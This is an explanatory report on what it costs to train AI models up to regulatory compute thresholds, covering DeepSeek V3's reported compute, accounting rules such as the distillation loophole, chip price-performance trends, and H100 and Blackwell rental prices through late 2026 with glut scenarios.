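In January, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its first paper because the number would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. Amodei guessed instead that turning V3 into R1 was very cheap. If DeepSeek's table is right, Amodei's guess was the better one, but peer review does not include auditing a company's chip records.

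Other developers publish similarly narrow figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese company, MiniMax. The MiniMax-M1 figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. It excludes the cost of training the model MiniMax started from and of pretraining that model further on 7.5 trillion tokens. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025.

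### V3's compute in FLOP

The Commission's hardware formula converts V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours into about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilisation. That is 40% of the EU threshold and 4% of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

Estimating from the model's design gives slightly less. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks that uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so the P in 6 × P × D is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place V3 far above the EU threshold.

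Epoch AI also estimated about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's design, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

Some people doubted that V3 could be so good with so little compute, because Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI replied that Llama lacked many of V3's design improvements, so one would expect it to get less out of each operation.

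All these estimates rely in part on what DeepSeek reported. Amodei noted that outsiders can verify the size of the publicly released model, but not the number of training tokens. Only a large error in the reported figures would change the legal result. To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train on 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported. With the reported GPU-hours, its chips would have had to average two-thirds of their 8-bit peak, almost three times the rate Epoch AI estimated. R1 adds only about 5% to the reported GPU-hours.

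The design formula also shows that DeepSeek saved money by using fewer operations than Meta, not by getting each one more cheaply. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so its 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times V3's total. Meta also used eleven times as many GPU-hours, so both companies got about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

The distinction matters because a compute threshold counts operations. At V3's rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million at $2 an hour and a run of 10^26 about $170 million, somewhat more than the $14 million and $140 million that the formula gives at 40% utilisation. V3 shows that a developer could train a strong model for under $6 million, but its run used only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold. In theory, 8-bit arithmetic can halve the cost, but it did not do so for V3. DeepSeek trained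 partly in 8-bit, and its chips still averaged only about a third of their 16-bit peak, perhaps partly because of their slower connections.

### How much compute goes into experiments

DeepSeek published no total for the research it excluded, but figures exist for three other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026, for Epoch AI) compares each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models.

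| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for tests of new methods at various scales, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs with the same formula as above, using rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining.

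The evidence for the OpenAI total is less direct. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that investors had seen in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents showed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%.

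The cost of OpenAI's final runs is also uncertain, because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it and OpenAI did not publish that model's compute. Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. Its estimate of GPT-4.5's cost ranges from $130 million, with every assumption at its low end, to $1.2 billion, with every assumption at its high end. Even the high figure would leave about three-quarters of the $5 billion for other work.

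These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers debug code or wait for the next job, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not the hardware it owns.

If V3's run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at these three companies, that research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million in total. This is only an analogy, and the total would also have to cover other models from the same period. It falls between the two numbers that people argued about in January 2025. The Decoder reported that estimates for the whole V3 project ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

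Research costs determine who can develop a strong model independently. Patel and colleagues noted that one of DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory when the model runs, had taken a team several months and a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute needed to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

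A follower can avoid some of this expense by learning from published methods or training on a leading model's outputs. For that reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits the prediction. But MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so they drew no firm conclusion. A company that copies a good recipe may be able to cross a threshold for little more than the cost of the final run, while one that has to find the recipe itself pays several times as much.

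### What should developers have to count?

A developer that wants to stay under a threshold has a reason to define training as narrowly as possible. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argued that developers should count all technical costs and compute upstream of the final system, including data creation, training a "teacher" model for distillation, repeated computation and discarded branches of a project. They criticised the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidelines that would let a developer train a model on a teacher's outputs without counting the teacher.

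Their example of this "distillation loophole" is V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on outputs from a model in the R1 series. The $5.576 million leaves out the compute used to train that "teacher" model, but the omission is probably small. Counting it would raise V3's total by about 5% if the teacher took as much compute as the R1 that DeepSeek later described, though it may have been a different model in the series with a different cost. The loophole matters more when a company trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. EU rules close it only partly, because they don't count the teacher's own training.

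Casper and colleagues proposed that developers not count the compute behind open models and data that they obtain for free, unless they released those resources themselves shortly before, for example within six months. Without this exception, a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national-security dangers, so that doing this work does not bring a developer closer to a threshold. It is hard to tell which safety work also improves a model, so developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact records do not exist.

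They also wanted separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could trigger the duties. Model-written text is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while text from human experts is expensive and takes none, so a developer could stay below a single limit by shifting its spending from one to the other. They also called for the thresholds and counting rules to be updated regularly, as often as every three or six months.

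General research is the hardest case. Casper and colleagues concede that a company's projects overlap, so some experiments will not belong clearly to one model. Counting those experiments could put V3 over the EU threshold. Its final run reached about a third of that threshold, so the experiments would need to have used more than twice as many operations as the run itself. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the compute outside final runs cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs. Some of that spending went to other models and some bought fewer operations per dollar, but a total of three times V3's final run is plausible. Neither the EU nor California lists such experiments as part of training, so V3 stays below their thresholds.

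## Has reaching the thresholds become cheaper?

Reaching the thresholds has become cheaper for developers that buy their chips. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by roughly 40% to 50% a year, so the hardware cost of a fixed number of operations has fallen by about 30% a year. For developers that rent, whether it has become cheaper depends on the year, because the hourly price of a given chip follows supply and demand. That price rose in 2026, and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run on rented H100s went from about $14 million in January to about $21 million in August.

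### Buying chips

The price-performance of a purchased chip is its speed divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The second rate multiplies price-performance by about 1.4 each year.

Epoch AI has since estimated a faster rate of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, and its lower end is below the older trend, so the speed-up is likely but not certain. The newer estimate divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them, so a chip that few companies bought hardly affects it.

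Price-performance improved by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, because most spending went to the H100, whose price Epoch AI puts at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Price-performance then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 2025 prices, the GB200, a Blackwell chip, delivers about 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

These prices give the value of the chips that a run uses up. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, a new $30,000 H100 loses about $1.11 of value an hour. At the usual 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the cost of each threshold is:

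| Chip and year of purchase | Price per chip | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | $30,000 | $7.8M | $78M |
| H100, 2024 | $28,000 | $7.3M | $73M |
| H100, 2025 | $26,000 | $6.7M | $67M |
| GB200, 2025 | about $37,000 | $3.8M | $38M |

The table covers only the chips. Adding servers, networking and buildings brings the owner's cost of 10^25 FLOP to the earlier estimates of $12 million on H100s and just under $6 million on Blackwell chips.

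The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. Price-performance grows tenfold in about seven years on the older machine-learning trend and in just under six on the newer one. If the newer trend continued, the hardware cost of 10^26 FLOP in about 2031 would be the same as that of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets. It prices the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, without the margin that an outside customer would pay. On that basis, Google's sixth-generation TPU offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would use up about $1 million worth of chips, at a price available only to Google.

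Epoch AI also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not raise the measured speed. The thresholds count operations in both formats equally, so for a developer that makes the switch, the cost of reaching a threshold falls faster than the trend.

The series ends in December 2025. AI server prices jumped soon afterwards, so buyers' costs may not have kept falling in 2026.

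### Renting an H100, 2023 to 2025

According to Cheah's *$2 H100s*, H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour in 2023 and then for more than $8. Start-ups were competing for chips to train a model before their next funding round, and deliveries ran at least six months late. At $8 an hour, 10^25 FLOP cost about $56 million and 10^26 about $560 million. Many rental companies demanded contracts of three to five years, with at least half of the money up front.

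By the start of 2024 an H100 rented for about $2.85 an hour, and in August 2024 customers could find them at auction for $1 to $2. Cheah, who co-founded a company that runs open models for customers, attributes the drop to several changes. Delayed chips had arrived, and the largest developers were leaving the public clouds to build their own clusters. Smaller companies were fine-tuning capable open models such as Meta's Llama 3 instead of training their own, which takes far fewer chips. Companies with multi-year contracts resold the time they no longer needed, often at a loss. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world needed more than 128 H100s for training, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed.

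A developer trying to reach 10^25 FLOP could not have rented enough compute at those auction prices, which applied to small blocks of chips for days or weeks. Cheah expected large, well-connected clusters to keep renting for at least $2.90 per chip per hour. At $2.90, 10^25 FLOP cost about $20 million.

Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents kept falling for all chips in 2025 and that people expected the decline to go on forever. SemiAnalysis recorded the low point for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour, a rate at which 10^25 FLOP would cost $12 million. Most observers expected Blackwell chips, which cost less per FLOP, to push H100 rents down further.

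### The rise in 2026

The rental price of an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Over the same months, the price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80.

Ornn, another company that tracks rental prices, produced a second set of figures, which Andreessen Horowitz published in October. Press accounts of these figures disagree. Asianet Newsable reports that prices rose since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Another iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives increases of 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips, and 9% for the old A100.

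The iXBT figures probably measure how far rents were above what they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. Asianet Newsable reports that this gap ranged from 9% to 143%, exactly the lowest and highest figures in the iXBT list. The H100 figures fit this explanation. On a six-year schedule, its rent would have fallen by about 13% between January and October, so a rent 35% above January's level is about 55% above the schedule. But the same calculation gives about 200% for the H200, which is higher than any figure in the list, so the explanation may be incomplete.

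Other evidence also agrees with a 35% rise, which would take a rent of about $2.00 in January to $2.70 in October. Completed neocloud rentals were priced at $2.74 in mid-October. On 28 November, EconoTimes put the implied price at $2.95.

The sources disagree about when the rise began. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contract prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35. According to iXBT, Ornn's prices for most chips fell in the first quarter and recovered only in April and May. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows Ornn's index, also reported that the B200 hit a low of $2.31 an hour in early March, then rose to $4.95 within six weeks. Both accounts could be right, since contract prices and short-term prices can move differently for a few months.

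The next table converts the H100 rents into the cost of each threshold, under the same assumptions as before.

| Date | Price basis for the H100 | Per GPU-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Original rental rate | $4.70 | $33M | $330M |
| 2023, height of the shortage | Market rate | over $8 | over $56M | over $560M |
| Early 2024 | Several providers | $2.85 | $20M | $200M |
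| August 2024 | Auctions of small blocks | $1–2 | $7M–14M | $70M–140M |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $12M | $119M |
| January 2026 | Silicon Data | just under $2 | $14M | $140M |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $16M | $165M |
| August 2026 | Silicon Data | nearly $3 | $21M | $210M |
| October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $19M | $192M |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied price | $2.95 | $21M | $207M |

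The rows mix several kinds of price, so a difference of about 10% between neighbouring rows may not reflect a real change in price. For example, prices appear to dip between August and October 2026, but the two figures come from different measures. The larger movements and the comparison between the two Silicon Data rows are more reliable.

Comparable daily prices may become easier to find. S&P Global Energy began publishing price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on 1 December 2026. It said the cost of comparable computing capacity is hard to judge because providers, services and contracts differ.

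### Why rents rose

Most accounts say the main cause is demand for *inference*, which means running finished models for users. SemiAnalysis pointed to image and video generators and especially to AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By March, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. AI laboratories were also renewing their leases on old H100 clusters, so those chips did not come back onto the market.

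The price of the H200 supports this explanation. The H200 performs the same number of operations per second as the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory, which helps when running large models. EconoTimes put its rent at $6.88 an hour on 28 November, more than twice the H100's $2.95. At those rents, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $48 million on H200s and $21 million on H100s. Renters were paying for memory, which doesn't count toward a threshold, and the price of the H100, which has less memory, rose far less.

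Cheap open models probably contributed too. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argued that demand for open models keeps older Nvidia chips in use, contrary to the usual accounting assumption that each new generation makes the last one obsolete. It found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn sells price data to people who trade and finance these chips, so it may have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the prices of old chips in 2026 are consistent with it.

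Nvidia gives a similar explanation. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that AI token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May and that this had increased usage, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese news report. She added that the large cloud companies and neoclouds were using all their Nvidia capacity. Nvidia benefits when investors believe this, and spending data support it less. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that AI usage had surged in 2026 while spending on it slowed sharply, because price cuts outweighed the extra use. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. Rents cannot keep rising indefinitely if customers pay less in total.

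Shortages limited the supply of new capacity. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 the contract prices of two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned clusters that would have added to the supply of chips for rent, because the expected return no longer justified the purchase.

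The evidence on electricity is less direct. S&P Global's research arm estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the servers it expects manufacturers to ship. SemiAnalysis also reported a surge in the prices of data-centre space and gas turbines. Both suggest that a lack of buildings and power may delay the use of chips, but neither shows how much this contributed to the 2026 rise in rents.

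### Signs of a turn in late November

By the end of November 2026 some sellers were struggling to find customers, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) reported that SpaceX, which rents out large AI clusters, had cut its price for smaller groups of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also offering about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour after Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on them. Ornn's transaction price for the H200 was $6.53 at the time.

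*周末鬼故事多一則？*, a news summary from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, noted that the price indexes from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn were fairly stable, even though brokers said that the prices of multi-year contracts had dropped sharply and that some AI companies were reselling chip time they did not need. The indexes mostly cover neoclouds, so they could miss a change among the largest cloud companies. The reselling also resembles what Cheah described in 2024, when prices were falling. But SpaceX's new Blackwell price was still high. At $10 to $12 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million to $33 million, more than on rented H100s.

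### Do thresholds become cheaper every year?

People often say that reaching the thresholds has become cheaper because chips keep improving. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, makes the more general claim that "the cost of training AI systems has decreased" as price-performance improved. This holds for the cost of one operation on newly bought hardware. But Our World in Data notes that its figures cover only the purchase price of chips, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. They also exclude the rental prices that developers without their own clusters pay.

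The rent of an H100 fell from $4.70 an hour in early 2023 to $2.95 in November 2026, or about 12% a year, less than half as fast as the hardware trend would suggest. It has hardly changed since the start of 2024. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, applied to the early-2024 cost of 10^26 FLOP (about $200 million), gives an expected cost of about $63 million by late November 2026. The actual cost was about $207 million on H100s and higher on B200s.

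The two series differ because better chips lower the cost of supplying computing power, but what customers pay also depends on how scarce the chips are. When chips are plentiful, competition pushes rents towards the owner's cost and renters benefit from better hardware, but when chips are scarce, rents rise to what the highest bidders will pay and the owners keep the gain. Both happened to the B200 in 2026. At Ornn's March low of $2.31 an hour, it could deliver 10^25 FLOP for about $6 million, less than half the cost on H100s. By late November its implied price was $9.52 an hour and the same run cost $26 million. The March price may have been hard to get, since SemiAnalysis reported that customers could find almost no B200s to rent that month.

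Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that chip rents rose by 20% to 70% over the year to December 2026 and that growing start-ups responded by signing three-year contracts or buying their own chips. Buying still takes far more money up front. Enough Blackwell chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days cost about $71 million, compared with $21 million to rent H100s for the same run in late November.

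## How cheap could it become in a compute glut?

A run of 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s might cost $3.5 million to $7 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP $35 million to $70 million, if a severe glut cut rents to between $0.50 and $1 per GPU-hour. Rents were nearly $3 in late November 2026. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and the last slump in H100 rents ended well above $1 for customers on one-year contracts.

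### Why rents can fall below the cost of the chips

A compute glut is a period in which companies have installed more AI chips than customers will rent at prices that repay the purchase. Suppose an owner spent $50,000 to install an H100 and can now rent it out for only $1 an hour. The chip will bring in at most $43,800 over five years, so the owner loses money on the purchase. But if the chip costs $0.45 an hour to run, each rented hour still recovers $0.55 of the purchase price, so the owner loses less by renting it out than by leaving it idle. Owners competing for too few customers can therefore keep cutting rents down to the running cost.

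Cheah calculated in 2024 that buying an H100 barely beat the stock market at a rent of $2.85 an hour and lost money below $1.65. He assumed the same $50,000, a five-year life, a customer for every hour and a rent that gradually halves. SemiAnalysis had estimated in December 2023 that even a fairly poor operator, borrowing at 13% interest, could cover all its costs at $1.525 an hour. Rents below about $1.50 therefore discourage new purchases of H100s, but the chips already installed stay on the market.

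Debt does not keep rental prices up, because the owner owes the interest whether or not the chip is rented. If the owner goes bankrupt, someone else buys the chips for less and can rent them out for less. A company that has leased more chips than it needs can charge even less, because it has to pay for the lease anyway and any income reduces its loss. Cheah described holders of underused clusters, typically of 64 to 512 chips, who undercut the main rental companies to be sure of finding customers.

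Newer chips also limit the rent that older ones can earn. The owner of a B200 needs about $2.50 an hour to break even, roughly $2 for depreciation and perhaps $0.50 for running costs. If competition pushed B200 rents down to that level, a customer who cared only about the number of operations would pay no more than about $1 an hour for an H100, since the B200 is two and a half times as fast.

### The running-cost floor

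An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts at full load, according to *TCO CALCULATOR*, an unsigned online guide to ownership costs. Cooling and power losses add to this. SemiAnalysis put the total at about 1.25 times the servers' own consumption in the newest GPU-cloud facilities and 1.4 times or more in most rented ones. With electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the cost for one chip is:

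10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.25 × $0.08 ≈ $0.13 per hour

Eight cents per kWh is a low price for electricity. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, assumes $0.12 and calculates an electricity cost of $152 a month per H100, or $0.21 an hour. It puts the average US commercial price in early 2026 at $0.13 to $0.14.

*TCO CALCULATOR* gives $150 to $250 per kilowatt per month for data centre space, or $0.26 to $0.44 per GPU-hour. Spheron estimates staff costs at $2.85 per GPU-hour for a single server, but only about $0.18 when the same people look after 128 chips. An operator with thousands of chips would pay even less per GPU-hour, and the low case below assumes $0.05 for staff and repairs together.

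| Running cost per H100-hour | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | $0.13 | $0.25 |
| Data-centre space | $0.26 | $0.44 |
| Staff and repairs | $0.05 | $0.18 |
| Total | $0.44 | $0.87 |

An efficient owner's floor is therefore about $0.45 an hour. If the owner also owns the building or has signed a long lease on the space, the space is a sunk cost, like the chips, and the floor covers only electricity, staff and repairs, or about $0.18 in the low case.

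### What the thresholds would cost

The table uses the same assumptions as before, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Scenario | Rent per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents return to their January 2026 level | $2.00 | $14M | $140M |
| Low end of the August 2024 auctions, but for a whole large cluster | $1.00 | $7M | $70M |
| Severe glut | $0.50 | $3.5M | $35M |
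| Floor for an efficient owner that pays for space | $0.45 | $3.2M | $32M |
| Floor for an owner whose space is already paid for | $0.18 | $1.3M | $13M |

At $0.50 an hour, 10^25 FLOP would cost less than the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for V3, even though V3 used about a third as many operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, which used about a fifth as many.

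The last two rows are limits that a market would approach only if owners had almost no other use for their chips. Cheap chips attract new uses, such as running open models for customers, which would probably keep rents above the floor.

### Buying chips at a distressed price

A developer could also buy chips from an owner that has failed. *TCO CALCULATOR* gives a price of $300,000 to $350,000 for a new eight-chip H100 server and a projected value after three years of 25% to 35% of that price, or $9,400 to $15,300 per chip. At the projected value, the 3,250 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would cost $30 million to $50 million, and the chips for 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much.

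Chips might sell for less in a forced sale. At 10% of the price of a new server, or about $4,000 per chip, the smaller cluster would cost $13 million and the larger one $132 million. Spread over three more years of use, the purchase price would be about $0.15 per chip-hour. With another $0.45 per chip-hour in running costs, 10^25 FLOP would cost $4.2 million and 10^26 would cost $42 million.

Those costs are slightly higher than renting at $0.50, and the buyer has to raise more money upfront. In return, the buyer can repeat a failed run or train a second model without finding another cluster.

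In 2026 the market for used chips was moving the other way. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, called it a seller's market. It reported that Mike Intrator, chief executive of the neocloud CoreWeave, said in August that the company had contracted out A100s from 2020 until 2029 at full price. The market would have to reverse sharply for chips to sell at 10%.

### How quickly rents fell last time

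The 2023 shortage soon turned into a slump. Cheah noted that Nvidia had projected in its marketing that H100s would rent for $4 an hour over four years, and that this projection failed in under 18 months. Rent for the newer B200 also fell, from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*.

In March 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball wrote in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that exuberance in the GPU rental market had cooled, as SemiAnalysis had predicted in December 2023.

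At their low in October 2025, one-year H100 contracts cost 64% less than the original 2023 rent. If rents fell by the same percentage from late November's $2.95 an hour, they would reach about $1.07, and it would cost $7.5 million to reach 10^25 FLOP and $75 million to reach 10^26. The October low was 79% below the $8 peak. A fall that large from $2.95 would bring rents to $0.63 and the two costs to $4.4 million and $44 million. The 64% fall is the better guide because the $8 peak reflected an unusual shortage.

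Rents stopped falling at about the level that covers an owner's full costs, three to four times the running-cost floor. The slump was also short, and contract prices had rebounded by March 2026. A developer that took six months to raise money and hire a team could therefore have missed the cheapest months.

### What cheap chips do not provide

A threshold-scale run needs thousands of chips working together for months, but spare capacity often comes in smaller pieces. According to Epoch AI, Amazon Web Services at first let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, with later extensions. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 512 H100s would take about 19 months.

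Elon Musk claimed in late November 2026 that rents were rising for large, complete training clusters and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). His company SpaceX rents out AI clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but Cheah had also expected large, well-connected clusters to keep a premium.

If the split is real, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s falls in the cheaper part of the market because it needs fewer than 5,000 chips. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs too many chips to qualify, even on B200s. A developer could get under Musk's line by spreading 10^26 FLOP over a year on about 3,200 B200s, but competitors could release better models in that time.

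Large clusters sometimes become available to rent, such as the roughly 50,000 H200s that SpaceX began offering in November. That cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months. At the asking price of around $5 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $350 million, far more than in any of the glut scenarios.

The chips also need a fast network, because in a large run they constantly exchange partial results. Cheah found that rental companies charged more for H100s linked by InfiniBand, a high-speed networking technology, than for those on ordinary Ethernet, which is good enough for running finished models. Much of the other cheap hardware he described in 2024 was unsuitable for a large run, because former cryptocurrency-mining chips had too little bandwidth and AMD's and Intel's alternatives were unproven in large training clusters. Few rental companies had run big clusters well. In 2025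 Patel, Chen and Nishball considered CoreWeave the only company outside the largest cloud providers with experience operating more than 10,000 H100s reliably.

A buyer of distressed chips also needs space and electricity. With cooling, 3,250 H100s draw 5 to 6 megawatts and 32,500 draw 52 to 58 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a new data centre usually takes one to two years to build, so a buyer without a site could wait longer for a building than for the chips.

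Salaries do not fall with chip rents. If a team of 20 engineers costs $300,000 a person each year, its annual payroll is $6 million, more than the compute for 10^25 FLOP at $0.50 an hour. Experiments get cheaper as rents fall, but they can still cost several times as much as the final run. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a developer whose final run cost $3.5 million would spend $15 million to $36 million on total research compute, unless it copied a published recipe.

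Training data remains an expense however little the chips cost. A run of 10^25 FLOP can take trillions of tokens of text, which someone has to collect and clean. A developer could reach the threshold by training on the same text many times, since repeated operations also count under the law, but it would take on the legal duties without getting a much better model.

Cheap compute makes a failed training run less expensive but doesn't recover the lost time. A team that discovers a fault two months into a 90-day run may have to start again, and its lease may end before the new run finishes.

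### Is a glut likely?

The strongest evidence for a glut at the end of 2026 comes from long leases. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of reporting by The Information, quotes an executive at an inference company as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Cheah said he had just agreed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, cites a broker who said that a well-known AI start-up with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue was reselling capacity.

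Short-term rents have fallen recently, but by less than they had risen. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews. But over the three months to early December it rose from $6.38 to $8.92, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report. At that rent, according to the report, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, whereas in a glut this would take years.

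Part of November's surplus came from the US government tightening export rules for four South-East Asian countries and announcing curbs on data centres that give Chinese firms remote access to restricted chips. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian operators then tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Ronit Jain, whose start-up Liquid Compute tracks the market, described a temporary influx of supply. His index for the B300, another Blackwell chip, fell 7% from the end of October to $7.19 an hour, still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Export rules can lower American rents by shifting capacity from Chinese to American customers, even if worldwide demand for AI does not fall.

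Slower growth at the largest customers is more worrying for chip owners. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly a fifth below its plan. OpenAI had committed to buying about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of the decade. Anthropic was still growing quickly, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, according to *CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN*, an article on a German investor site.

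The same article shows how a shortfall at a few AI companies could reach the rental market. CoreWeave's two largest customers provided about 54% of its revenue in the third quarter. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest on revenue of $3.66 billion and made a loss. If either of those customers cut its orders, the company would have to find new customers quickly while still servicing its debt. But lenders did not seem alarmed, and in early December they oversubscribed a $4.3 billion loan to the company.

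The investor Michael Burry warned that prices could fall further if the reports of falling rents were true. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the world had built far too little computing infrastructure, at a time when his company was struggling to raise money. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that the analyst firm New Street Research played down SpaceX's price cut for small Blackwell clusters, which it saw as bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid.

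中财网 raises a different worry, that manufacturers may ship more chips than data centres can install. That would hurt Nvidia, but rents might not fall, because uninstalled chips can't be rented out. A growing number of Democrats in the US have proposed limits on data-centre construction, which would restrict supply in a similar way. McKay points out that the limits could also let AI companies out of their contracts, which would reduce demand.

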